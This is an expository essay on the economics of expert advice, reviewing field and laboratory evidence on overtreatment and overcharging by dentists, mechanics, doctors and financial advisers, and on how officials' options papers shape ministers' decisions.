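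Balafoutas and co-authors (2017) returned to the Athens taxis with passengers who mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare. Rasch and Waibel report that these passengers were about 13 per cent more likely to pay too much. The economists call this second-degree moral hazard. Insured people tend to be less careful about costs, which is ordinary moral hazard, and here the seller expects that carelessness and takes advantage of it.

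A higher bill for an insured client is not always dishonest, however, since a doctor may prescribe a better and more expensive drug because the patient can now afford it. Lu (2014) separated this concern for the patient from the profit motive in Chinese hospitals by varying whether the patient had insurance and whether the patient planned to buy the drug at the hospital, where the doctor would earn a share of the price. Gottschalk and colleagues report that doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients only when they stood to gain from the sale, whereas concern for the patient would have led them to prescribe better drugs to insured patients whether or not they stood to gain.

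Insurance may also make experts less careful. In a laboratory market with 576 participants, Balafoutas and colleagues let some experts choose how much to spend on an accurate diagnosis. These experts spent less when the client had insurance, and insured clients were less likely to get the right treatment. The market as a whole still did better with insurance because more clients sought treatment.

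### Spare capacity and financial trouble

The Zurich results fit Darby and Karni's argument that sellers with idle capacity do unnecessary work. When the patient phoned for an appointment, he noted the earliest date offered. The average wait was 6.2 working days for dentists who later recommended a filling and 9.8 for the others. The chance of a needless filling fell by about one percentage point with each extra day of waiting.

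The number of dentists nearby made no difference. Many earlier studies used the density of doctors in an area to gauge how much they needed work, but Gottschalk and colleagues found both busy and idle dentists at every level of density. A practice's general price level did not matter either. The researchers argue that a dentist with an empty chair gains from any profitable filling, however small the profit.

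Dentists early in their careers may have the most empty appointments. Among dentists with an informative website, which may be a sign that they were looking for patients, 29 of the 67 who had held a Swiss licence for 18 years or less recommended a filling, compared with 8 of the 52 who had held one for longer. There was also weak evidence that dentists who owned their practice, and so kept the profit, recommended more fillings than employees.

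Schneider similarly found that garages were more likely to recommend repairs when they had spare capacity. Three of the six German garages that overcharged had debts greater than their assets, compared with 12 per cent of the honest ones. Rasch and Waibel argue that a firm close to bankruptcy has less to lose if a customer catches it overcharging.

None of these researchers could assign empty appointment books or debts at random. Patients may avoid a bad dentist, for example, who would then have both short waits and poor diagnoses. The same caution applies to Rasch and Waibel's finding that garages with many competitors overcharged less. Five of the six that overcharged had fewer rivals within ten kilometres than the typical garage, but six cases are very few to draw conclusions from. The evidence on capacity is stronger because it comes from both dentists and mechanics and agrees with the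 theory.

### Reputation, ratings and second opinions

Schneider tested the effect of reputation by having visitors pose either as possible regular customers or as people who would never return. The possible regulars got no better repairs, and only the diagnosis fee seemed to depend on the prospect of repeat business.

Rasch and Waibel used a garage's location as a proxy for how much it depends on its reputation. Garages near a motorway serve many drivers who have broken down on a journey and will not return. Three of the six garages that overcharged were within 1.5 kilometres of a motorway, compared with 27 per cent of the others. The association was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for competition, finances and competence, but not when they added 25 garages from a single chain. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect the hope of repeat business to keep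 mechanics honest.

The hope of repeat business can even reward the wrong behaviour. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied stations that test exhaust emissions in California. Motorists were 30 per cent more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, so a station that wants to keep its customers has a reason to be lenient.

Online ratings gave some indication of which computer repair shops charged less, even though customers cannot tell whether a repair was necessary. Kerschbamer and colleagues took laptops to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops with above-average ratings charged €43 for the repair and the others charged €60, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The reviews were mostly about friendliness and whether the repair had worked, with little about price. Shops that visibly treat customers well may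 also be more honest about things customers cannot check.

The poorly rated shops were more expensive, and in the earlier part of the experiment they also raised their prices most after a wrong guess or a high price limit. But the ratings helped only if they were genuine. Among the reviews that Yelp, a review site, considers unreliable, shops with more praise had higher prices.

Another visible sign that patients in Zurich could have used was whether the dentist displayed the practice's price level. The law requires this, but about 60 per cent of dentists did not do it. Those who did were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling, after allowing for other differences. The notice itself is unlikely to have made them honest. Dentists who follow the rule on prices may also tend to follow treatment guidelines.

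Gottschalk and colleagues also worked out when a second opinion would be worth paying for. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that he needs a filling. If every dentist recommends a filling when it is necessary, and 28 per cent do so when it is not, the first recommendation raises his chance of needing one only to 54 per cent. A second diagnosis costs about 93 francs and could save him the 535 francs for the filling. At these prices, it is worthwhile for any patient who, before the first visit, put his chance of needing a filling below 47 per cent. If he values the time and trouble of the extra visit at 50 francs, the threshold falls to 32 per cent. The calculation assumes that the second dentist's errors are independent of the first one's, which may be too optimistic if the X-ray is misleading.

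### Financial and insurance advisers

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested whether financial advisers correct their clients' mistaken plans. They sent trained visitors with different investments to ask for advice. Some visitors had been buying whatever had recently done well, which is usually a mistake but creates business for advisers. Others held a cheap, well-diversified index fund, which suits most small investors but earns an adviser very little.

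The advisers tended to encourage visitors who chased past returns, a mistake that paid the advisers well. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to visitors who already had the cheap index fund, which was a sensible investment but paid the advisers little. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer write that advisers generally preferred products that served their own interests.

This pattern fits the incentives, but the study cannot show that the advisers knew their advice was bad. An adviser who sincerely believes that skilled managers beat the market would also recommend the expensive fund. The right advice is also less certain than the right repair for a loose memory module, because it depends on the client's circumstances and on how the researchers judge investments.

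Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) found a clearer case in the Indian market for life insurance. A term policy covers the client for a fixed number of years and pays out only on death, while a whole-life policy combines insurance with savings. A client could get more from a term policy and a separate savings account than from a whole-life policy at the same cost. But agents earned much higher commissions on whole-life policies. Visitors posed as customers and asked agents for advice. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that the share of suitable recommendations was as low as 5 per cent.

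The agents also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs about which product they needed. The laptop owners who blamed the main board had a similar experience, but the agents only had to leave the customer's mistake uncorrected rather than invent a problem.

During the study, a new rule made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy. Agents responded by recommending that policy less often and offering other products that also paid high commissions but that the rule did not cover. The rule did little to remove the conflict of interest because these agents, unlike the advisers in the laboratory experiments on disclosure, could switch to another product.

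## Medical, property and investment records

Hospitals, insurers and investment firms keep records of millions of expert decisions, such as whether to perform a major operation or how to invest retirement savings. The records show, for example, that a woman gave birth by caesarean, but not whether she needed the operation. Nobody knows what share of women should have a caesarean.

Economists therefore compare groups of clients who probably had similar needs, but whose experts were paid differently or who differed in how much they themselves knew about the service. If the groups got different treatment, need is unlikely to be the reason. However, patients who look alike in the records may differ in ways that only their doctors noticed, so the reliability of each result depends on how similar the groups' needs really were.

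### The dispute over supplier-induced demand

Health economists speak of supplier-induced demand when patients accept treatment because a doctor has steered them towards it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer use the term as another name for overtreatment. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2015) uses a narrower definition from the economist Thomas McGuire, in which the doctor influences the patient's demand against the doctor's own view of what is best for the patient. A surgeon who recommends a useless operation in good faith has overtreated the patient but has not induced demand in McGuire's sense.

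Economists have argued since the 1970s about how common this is. Early studies found more surgery in areas with more surgeons, but surgeons may settle where more patients need surgery. In 1994, Dranove and Wehner applied the same method to childbirth and got the implausible result that having more obstetricians led to more pregnancies. Researchers then turned to studying sudden changes in doctors' incomes or fees that were unrelated to patients' health.

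Even clear evidence that doctors respond to fees does not prove that they steer patients. A doctor may offer more of a useful treatment when it pays better, just as a baker may bake more bread when the price rises, without deceiving anyone. Johnson and Rehavi point out that treatment could rise with fees even if patients knew as much as their doctors. To establish steering, researchers have to show that patients' ignorance affected their treatment.

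### What happens when doctors' pay changes

American fertility fell in the 1970s, which left obstetricians with fewer births to attend. A caesarean usually pays them more than a vaginal birth. Gruber and Owings (1996) compared the fall in births within each state with the change in its caesarean rate. Johnson and Rehavi report that, in this study, a 5 per cent fall in obstetricians' incomes raised the caesarean rate by one percentage point. The Zurich dentists with short waiting lists behaved similarly, but the evidence on obstetricians is stronger because they did not cause the fall in births.

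Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, paid a smaller extra fee for a caesarean than private insurers did. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1998), in *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity*, estimated that this difference could explain between half and three quarters of the gap in caesarean rates between Medicaid and private patients. According to Johnson and Rehavi, each extra $100 for a caesarean raised the rate by 0.7 percentage points.

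*Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, a replication with the same data, found that unrelated trends explained much of that estimated effect and that the original study had accidentally left out some births. The corrected estimate was about one percentage point for an extra $1,000, though in more recent dollars than the original.

Caesareans became more common when obstetricians' incomes fell, but less common when the fee for a caesarean fell. *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, offers an explanation for such differences. When fees fall for a group of patients, doctors who depend on that group lose a lot of income and may do more work to make up for it. Medicaid patients are a small part of most doctors' practices, so a lower Medicaid fee mainly makes the operation less worthwhile for the doctor.

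The best evidence on fees comes from an administrative change in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare adjusts doctors' fees to local costs, and in 1997 it merged its 210 fee areas into 89. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) uses the resulting changes in pay. For example, Wisconsin went from eight fee areas to one, which generally raised fees in rural areas and lowered them in cities. Neighbouring Minnesota had a single area throughout, so its rural counties indicate what would have happened in rural Wisconsin without the change.

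A 2 per cent rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3 per cent more care, an effect that took several years to build up. Trends in care had not differed between the areas before 1997. Doctors hardly changed the number of services they provided, but the average service became more intensive. The response was strongest for procedures that patients can often postpone or do without, such as cataract surgery, and small for cancer treatment and dialysis.

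Among heart patients, the extra care had no clear effect on deaths, heart attacks or hospital stays, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The results show that pay influences treatment most where the need is least clear. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer take the study as a sign of overtreatment, but the results do not quite show that, since some of the extra cataract operations may have been worth having.

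### Doctors who buy their own scanners

A doctor who buys a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner goes from advising patients on scans to selling them. Baker (2010), in *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending*, compared how American doctors behaved before and after they began billing for MRI. Deshchenko (2010) reports that the data were a 20 per cent random sample of Medicare claims by neurologists and orthopaedic specialists from 1999 to 2005. After orthopaedic specialists began billing for scans, their patients had about 38 per cent more of them within 30 days of a first visit. Spending on the patients' other care also rose.

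HealthExec, a trade publication, quotes Baker as saying that more imaging may benefit some patients, but that payments in those years could greatly exceed the cost of buying and running a scanner.

A later study, *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume* (2015), found no such increase. It matched 23 orthopaedic practices that bought a scanner between 2007 and 2009 with 23 similar practices that did not, and compared each doctor's use of MRI in the year before the purchase with the year after. Scans became more common in both groups, and the increases did not differ significantly. The buyers had ordered more scans than the others even before the purchase, which makes sense, because a practice that uses MRI heavily gains most from having its own scanner.

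This is a serious objection to studies that only compare owners with non-owners, and to those that follow owners over time without a comparison group. It applies even more strongly to studies that identified owners by how many patients they referred to one facility, then used ownership to explain the referrals. But the sample of 46 practices is small, and the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, whose members own many of these scanners, supported the survey that identified the practices. The effect of ownership on scanning is therefore less certain than the 38 per cent figure suggests.

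Many Japanese doctors sell the drugs they prescribe. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that Iizuka (2007) found these doctors' prescriptions responded to the markup on each drug, as the theory of expert sellers predicts.

### Doctors as patients

If doctors steer patients who know less than they do, they should have less influence over patients who are also doctors. In a Swiss survey by Domenighetti and co-authors (1993), doctors reported having had one of seven major operations a third less often than other people. But doctors may also be healthier or more afraid of surgery, so the survey alone is weak evidence of steering.

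Johnson and Rehavi studied the choice between cesarean and vaginal delivery, which nearly every mother and her obstetrician face, and compared hospitals with opposite financial incentives. They matched California's register of doctors with its birth records for 1996 to 2005 and found 3,286 first-time mothers who were doctors. They compared these women with other first-time mothers from families in which at least one parent had a college degree.

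In their model, the obstetrician does not know whether a patient can judge the advice, but can guess from the patient's occupation. An informed patient refuses an unnecessary caesarean and is annoyed by the suggestion. Let p be the chance that the patient is informed and π the extra profit from a caesarean. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery to patients whose need falls short of the proper threshold by up to π(1 − p)/2p. This maximum shortfall is 2π when p is 0.2, but only π/8 when p is 0.8. If a caesarean is less profitable than a vaginal birth, π is negative and the obstetrician recommends too few caesareans.

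In ordinary hospitals, where a caesarean pays more than a vaginal birth, mothers who were doctors had a caesarean rate 2.1 percentage points, or about 7 per cent, lower than comparable mothers. The whole difference came from operations that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun. Doctors were just as likely as other mothers to schedule a caesarean in advance, so they were not simply more opposed to surgery. Their choice of hospital explained only about a fifth of the gap. In Texas, where the records also named the obstetrician, a gap of 6.5 per cent remained between doctors and other mothers treated by the same obstetrician.

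About 15 per cent of Californian births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation. Nearly all of its doctors drew a salary, and groups of them could earn extra by staying under budget, so both hospital and doctor gained from avoiding caesareans. Mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean rate about 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital, after allowing for differences in risk, so their rate in the organisation's hospitals was higher than that of other mothers.

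This reversal is hard to explain by temperament. If doctors had fewer caesareans because they were more willing to take risks or in a hurry to return to work, they should have had fewer in every hospital. The gap in Texas also varied by field. Doctors in relevant fields such as obstetrics, surgery and anaesthesia had a caesarean rate 3 to 4 percentage points below that of mothers who were not doctors, while the rate for doctors in less relevant fields was only slightly lower.

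The doctors' lower caesarean rate did not come with worse health. In ordinary hospitals, they had fewer infections and serious tears than other mothers, and their babies needed a breathing tube less often. Johnson and Rehavi could not rule out that obstetricians take more care with a colleague. A doctor's own choice may not be the right one for society either, since insurance pays most of her bill too.

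The obstetrician gains little from the extra caesareans. Under Medicare's fees, a caesarean paid about $370 more than a vaginal birth, so two extra caesareans per hundred births add roughly $7 per birth to the obstetrician's income. They add about $120 per birth to hospital charges. In a report on WRVO (2013), a public radio station, Johnson said she thought doctors were unlikely to be aware of the part money seemed to play.

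Later studies found less benefit from medical knowledge. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which patients could consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor, describes the evidence on informed patients as mixed and cites two studies that found only limited effects. Frakes and co-authors (2021) studied doctors as patients in the American military's health system. Artmann and co-authors (2022) studied people with a doctor in the family by comparing parents whose children had won or lost the lotteries that once decided who could enter Dutch medical schools. Because of the lottery, the two groups of parents were alike on average, even in ways that no record captures, so this comparison is fairer than the one between doctors and other mothers.

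An effect may be unusually easy to find in caesareans, because the fee is higher for surgery, guidelines on when to stop labour are vague, and a woman in labour cannot go elsewhere for a second opinion. Even a patient whose daughter is a doctor may be alone with his own doctor when he has to decide.

Informed patients do not always follow standard advice, either. Finkelstein and co-authors (2022) found that patients with a doctor in the family followed medical guidelines less closely than others. The doctors may have known when a guideline did not suit their relatives, or may have trusted their own judgement too much. Researchers cannot tell which from the records unless they know the right choice for each patient.

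### Estate agents selling their own houses

An estate agent advises a seller whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one. In an invented example, waiting two more weeks would raise the price by €10,000, and the agent personally keeps 1.5 per cent of the price. The agent would earn an extra €150 for two more weeks of viewings, and the owner would get nearly all the rest. The agent therefore has a reason to recommend the first reasonable offer. An agent selling their own house would keep the whole gain and so would not have this reason.

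Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared houses that real estate agents sold for clients with the agents' own houses. The agents' own houses stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer and sold for about 3.7 per cent more, after controlling for the features in the listing. The gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, which fits agents steering clients towards quick sales better than it fits agents owning nicer houses than the listings reveal. Another possible explanation is that agents are under less pressure to move.

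An agent selling their own house is both expert and client, whereas a doctor giving birth is still another doctor's patient. Comparing these sales with sales of clients' houses therefore shows what agents do when the conflict of interest disappears, but not whether they knowingly gave clients bad advice or just worked less hard for them.

### Advisers with misconduct records

Financial advisers in the United States have public disciplinary records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these to follow the whole profession from 2005 to 2015, and found that 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but other firms hired many of them, often firms that already employed more offenders.

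The repeat offences suggest that some advisers are persistently less honest or less careful than others, and that losing a job does not stop them from advising clients. But misconduct enters the record only after somebody notices it and complains, so the records probably omit much of the harm. They also omit advisers who break no rules but recommend poor investments to everyone.

### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

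*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examines how financial advisers invest their own money. It uses data from two Canadian firms on the accounts of 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients from 1999 to 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold and had no legal duty to put clients' interests first. If they recommended expensive funds only for the commission, they should have avoided such funds in their own accounts.

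Linnainmaa and colleagues show that they did not. In the table, a passive fund is one that follows a market index, usually at low cost.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fund charge | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Past-year ranking of funds bought (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return compared with the benchmark, after all costs and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

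The advisers bought expensive funds, traded often and chased past returns, slightly more than their clients did. They lost about as much as their clients by doing so, even after counting the commissions they received on their own purchases.

To check whether clients had chosen advisers who shared their taste in funds, the researchers looked at clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the business. Before the change, only about 1 per cent of these clients' purchases coincided with a purchase by their future adviser. Afterwards, the overlap rose more than fourfold, to nearly its level with the old adviser, so the advice was shaping what clients bought.

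Several results count against the idea that advisers held bad funds only for show, to persuade clients to buy them. More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the study, and those who kept an account still preferred expensive, actively managed funds even though they had no clients left to persuade. Advisers with more of their own money at stake relative to their clients' money invested more like their clients, although pretending would have cost them more. Advisers who bought bad funds only for show would also have kept better ones on the side, but these advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

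Most of these advisers seem to have believed what they told clients. But *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Advisers elsewhere may differ from those at the two Canadian firms in the study.

Financial incentives can still matter when every adviser is sincere. A firm that relies on commissions can profit by hiring people who believe in expensive funds, because they will sell those funds with a clear conscience. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it explains their results, since the advisers were independent and the firms checked little beyond their licences. Clients did not avoid the costly advisers either, as advisers who held the most expensive funds had, if anything, more clients than the rest.

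### Remedies for self-interest and for sincere error

The Canadian advisers' own investment accounts matter for policy because the usual remedies assume that advisers act out of self-interest. Australia and the United Kingdom banned commissions in 2012 and 2013, and in 2016 the US Department of Labor completed a rule requiring advisers on retirement accounts to put clients first. The US Council of Economic Advisers had estimated that ending conflicts of interest would raise returns on retirement accounts by a percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain, because an adviser who already invests the client's money like his own has no conflict to remove.

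| Remedy | Adviser steers clients for profit | Adviser is sincerely wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban commissions, or make them equal | Removes the reason to steer | Leaves the advice unchanged |
| Require advisers to put clients first | Helps if somebody can enforce it | Adviser believes he already does |
| Disclose what the adviser earns | May help or backfire | Warns of the wrong problem |
| Ask what the adviser buys for himself | An honest answer exposes the conflict | An honest answer gives false reassurance |
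| Train advisers and test their knowledge | Leaves the motive in place | Can correct the mistake |

Licensing could make advice more expensive, as it does medical care, and a regulator would have to decide what good advice is, which would limit investors' choices. A second opinion helps against a self-interested adviser if the second adviser has nothing to sell. It helps much less when the whole profession shares an error, and in the Canadian data nearly all advisers preferred active funds.

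Self-interest and sincere error are also harder to separate than the table implies. An obstetrician may sincerely believe that more patients need surgery when surgery pays better, and would then pass any test of sincerity. Changing the fee could still change the treatment, as it did under Medicare. Researchers can test whether an expert believes his own advice by looking at what he chooses for himself, but they need a change in his pay to test whether money affects that advice.

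A client can guard against both problems if she can compare the results with a simple alternative. For example, an investor can compare her returns with those of a cheap index fund, even if she doesn't know why her adviser chose something else. A mother who has had a caesarean has no such comparison, because she cannot find out how the birth would have gone without one.

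## How officials' options papers shape ministers' and presidents' decisions

In an options paper, officials describe a problem, set out some possible responses and usually recommend one. The minister or president who chooses among them can rarely find out how the other options would have turned out. Evidence about these papers is thinner than evidence about surgeons or fund advisers, and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews, votes on school budgets and experiments on how people choose from short lists.

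### Where the official has a choice

Suppose a minister asks for ways to reduce deaths on country roads. Her official first has to decide what the problem is. If he treats it as speeding, the paper will compare cameras with fines and leave out dangerous junctions. He then draws up a list of options and shortens it. He may drop the option of a lower speed limit because the police dislike it, and the minister will probably not know that he considered it.

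The official also chooses what to compare each option with. Suppose cameras would cost €40 million and save 30 lives a year, while new road markings would cost €10 million and save 25. Compared with doing nothing, the cameras cost about €1.3 million for each life saved per year. Compared with the markings, they cost €6 million for each extra life saved per year. Both figures are correct, and the official decides which one goes in the summary. He also decides how many years of maintenance to count, which option comes first and which one to recommend. He has to make these choices because no minister could read a paper that included everything.

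In Britain, the officials who write options papers are often quite junior. *How Policy is Really Made* (Page, 2006) draws on interviews with about 120 officials who worked on regulations and about 150 who did other policy work, most of them several ranks below the top. Their instructions were often vague. One team redesigning the government's grant to local authorities heard little more than that the new system should be fairer and easier to understand, aims that Page considers almost contradictory. Another official had to decide for himself what a white paper on a major public service should cover.

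Officials who needed guidance asked the minister for a "steer", a loose instruction that either side could later revise. One way to get a steer was to offer alternatives, and most officials stressed that these could be straw men, included only to be rejected.

Many of these officials were not experts in the usual sense. They had been in their posts for an average of 17 months, and 69 per cent were not doing work similar to what they had done before. One had never worked on policy when a manager told him to write regulations for a major agency. He got help from a colleague's uncle, who was a member of parliament. A mechanic knows more about cars than the owner does, but an official like this may know little more about the subject than the minister. His advantage comes from having written the paper and knowing what he left out.

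### Kissinger's three options

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, described how departments rig options papers. In an extract from his 1979 memoir, published in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, he wrote that departments develop a preferred policy instead of a range of choices. A department that has to present options typically offers "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option". The preferred option is usually in the middle, so a president who knew nothing could satisfy every department by always choosing the second of three.

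Kissinger was describing a general habit, so his claim can't be checked against a particular paper. He also had a stake in it, because his White House staff competed with the departments for influence over the president. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books found "a compulsion to be right" in the memoir, and little about how Kissinger had gained power over the bureaucracy. In *Kissinger Remembers*, a Harvard International Review reviewer complained that the book kept repeating a few favourite themes, including "the horrors of bureaucracy". Kissinger's description is more believable because Page's officials, who had no obvious reason to criticise their own work, also mentioned straw men.

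### The Afghanistan troop review of 2009

In the autumn of 2009, President Obama was deciding whether to send more troops to Afghanistan. The journalist Bob Woodward reconstructed the review from interviews and documents, and *Woodward*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, quotes his account of a meeting on 11 November. Obama, who had asked for a range of options, told his military advisers, "You have given me one option." There were nominally four, but everyone had agreed that two were not feasible, and the other two were variations on sending 40,000 troops. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, protested that the military had tried to present a range, but then conceded the point.

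Vice President Joe Biden had worked with General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, on another option, a "hybrid" plan for 20,000 troops who would hunt insurgents and train Afghan forces. Mullen did not want to take it to the president and told Cartwright, "We're not providing that."

Mullen later explained that he "didn't see any other path". Woodward reports in *Obama's Wars* that General David Petraeus warned that the Afghan government would gradually lose territory without the 40,000 troops, which he called "a recipe for a slow loss". The writer at Outside the Beltway preferred some version of Biden's plan but thought the commanders had acted legitimately, because they saw no honourable alternative. Advisers who believe only one course can work will struggle to write three serious options, and a demand for three may produce straw men.

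The two sides disagreed about the options partly because they also disagreed about the aim. Obama had announced in March that the goal was to defeat al-Qaeda. Thomas Donilon, the deputy national security adviser, argued that this did not require a long campaign to defeat the Taliban, which he said would cost a trillion dollars and take six to eight years. A commander who thought that al-Qaeda would return if the Taliban won may have believed that sending 20,000 troops would cost less but still fail.

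Obama chose to send 30,000 troops. Cartwright noticed that this was halfway between 40,000 and the hybrid plan's 20,000. It was also halfway between the 35,000 that Robert Gates, the defence secretary, wanted and the 25,000 that Cartwright was by then proposing. But 30,000 was the lowest figure in an option that Gates had submitted three weeks earlier, so Obama might have reached it without the hybrid plan. Obama told his staff that it would be politically easier to send only 10,000 trainers, and Donilon replied that Gates might resign if he did. In the agenda-setter model, a bad fallback gives the proposer more power, and losing a respected defence secretary would have made sending only trainers a worse fallback.

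Woodward's account depends on who talked to him. It is fairly reliable about what people said at a meeting with many witnesses, but less reliable about their motives. No account of a single decision can show what Obama would have done with a better set of papers.

### A British definition that was hard to undo

Ministers can also lose control of a decision by agreeing to a detail without thinking it through, even if nobody wrote it to mislead them. Page calls this "locking in". His example is Britain's scheme to compensate British people whom the Japanese had interned during the Second World War. Defence ministers became committed to defining "British" by ancestry, which excluded some people who had been interned as British subjects. Page cites the Parliamentary Ombudsman's 2005 investigation as evidence that this definition was untenable and that the minister had considerable difficulty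 trying to reverse it.

An ombudsman can demand a department's files, so an ombudsman's report is better evidence of who agreed to what than a memoir is. However, ombudsmen investigate when something has gone wrong, so their reports cannot show how often ministers approve such details without trouble.

Sometimes there is no record of a minister's decision. Before Scotland had its own parliament, officials at the Scottish Office appear to have believed that the secretary of state had approved the new parliament building project. Nobody could find a record of his approval, and he had died by the time the question arose. In Page's view, small details can decide whether a policy works at all. For example, a law on dangerous dogs can be powerful or almost useless, depending on how it defines a dangerous dog.

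### Why people choose the middle option

Kissinger's straw men should have no effect on a minister who knows what she wants, because adding a bad option does not make another one better. But people who are unsure often respond to such additions. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that a product became more popular when it was the middle option, which he called the compromise effect.

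Simonson asked 372 business students to choose among products, each described by two figures. One set of questions used five calculators, and those with more functions were also more likely to need repair. Each student saw three neighbouring models from this range, so the same calculator was in the middle for some students and at one end for others.

| Calculator | Share when at one end | Share when in the middle |
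|---|---|---|
| 16 functions, 3% chance of repair | 26% | 48% |
| 24 functions, 5% chance of repair | 36% and 47% | 45% |
| 32 functions, 7% chance of repair | 29% | 40% |

The 24-function model has two figures in the second column because it was at the top of one list and at the bottom of another. Across 11 products of various kinds, a product's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. The increase was statistically significant for nine of the 11, though only weakly for one of them.

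The effect appeared even when the extra option was unavailable. Students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4 per cent chance. The questionnaire also described a third battery that they could not have. Sixty-six per cent chose the 12-hour battery when the third was a 10-hour battery that never corroded, but only 40 per cent did when it was a 16-hour battery with a 6 per cent chance of corrosion. An infeasible option in a briefing paper could therefore influence a decision even if everyone involved knows it is infeasible.

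People may choose the middle option because it feels safe. Simonson asked 100 other students how the class would judge various choices. They expected a middle option to draw less criticism, although they did not think it would be easier to justify. When he asked whom they would be more likely to criticise, 65 picked a student who tended to avoid middle options, and 35 picked one who tended to choose them. Some called the second kind of student "wishy washy".

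If fear of criticism causes the compromise effect, the effect should be stronger in ministers, who have to defend their decisions in public. The evidence is mixed. In a pilot study with 147 students, the effect was stronger among those who expected to justify their choices to the class. In the main experiment, the difference was only 2.6 points and was not statistically significant.

Simonson also tested another kind of straw man, an option plainly worse than one particular rival. In a choice between two beers, 31 per cent of students chose the cheaper one. This rose to 43 per cent when students were also offered a third beer that was clearly worse than the cheap one, and fell to 19 per cent when the third beer was clearly worse than the expensive one. Later researchers have questioned how far this result applies outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) identified only five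 studies that had found the effect with options described more realistically than by pairs of numbers, and could not replicate any of them.

The tables of costs and benefits in options papers resemble Simonson's questionnaires, but ministers know far more about their own policies than his students knew about calculators, and they can ask questions. The 30,000 troops Obama sent were also a middle figure, though ordinary bargaining between Gates and Cartwright would explain that number just as well as a preference for middle options.

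### School budgets in Oregon

Votes on school budgets provide a larger sample. In Oregon, the school administration proposed a budget and voters could only accept or reject it, as in Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model. If they rejected it, spending reverted to a level based on the state constitution. In many districts, that level was too low to run the schools. A district could try again several times a year, but in some districts repeated failure closed the schools for months.

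In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 Oregon school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. The model predicts that administrators will ask for more when rejection would close the schools. The researchers estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to stay open. Districts that would have had just under that amount after a rejection proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts that would have had just over it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 per cent.

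Administrators gained even more from voters' ignorance of state aid. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, out of average proposed spending of $957. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if they were unaware of almost all of this aid. The aid did not lower local taxes, so proposed spending was about 30 per cent higher than it would have been without it. Voters also underestimated how much money the schools would have if the budget failed. If they had known about all the aid, voters in nearly every district would have seen that the schools could stay open even if the budget failed.

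Voters approved the budget at the first attempt in 69 of the 111 districts. After losing the first vote, administrators in 16 of the other 42 proposed the same budget again, and those in three asked for slightly more. Every district passed a budget within four votes. A threat to close the schools may bring more parents to the polls each time.

Districts with low fallbacks may have differed in other ways, and the researchers inferred voters' ignorance from spending instead of asking voters what they knew. A change in the law provides a better test of the threat. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed that a district whose budget failed could spend at least as much as in the previous year, without adjusting for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited administrators' ability to use a low fallback to get large budgets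 approved.

The results may depend on the size of the organisation. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York State in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest budget they could get, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the typical voter wanted. Perhaps people in small districts know more about their schools.

A minister has more power than these voters, because she can amend a proposal or ask for another paper. But if she has a deadline and no time to study the subject, she is in much the same position and depends on her officials to tell her what will happen if she rejects the proposal.

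### Do officials want bigger budgets?

The agenda-setter model assumes that whoever makes the proposal wants to spend as much as possible. Similarly, the economist William Niskanen assumed in his 1971 book on bureaucracy that the head of a government bureau tries to maximise its budget. Until then, economists had usually assumed that officials acted selflessly to correct market failures, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013). Niskanen revised his theory in important ways in 1975.

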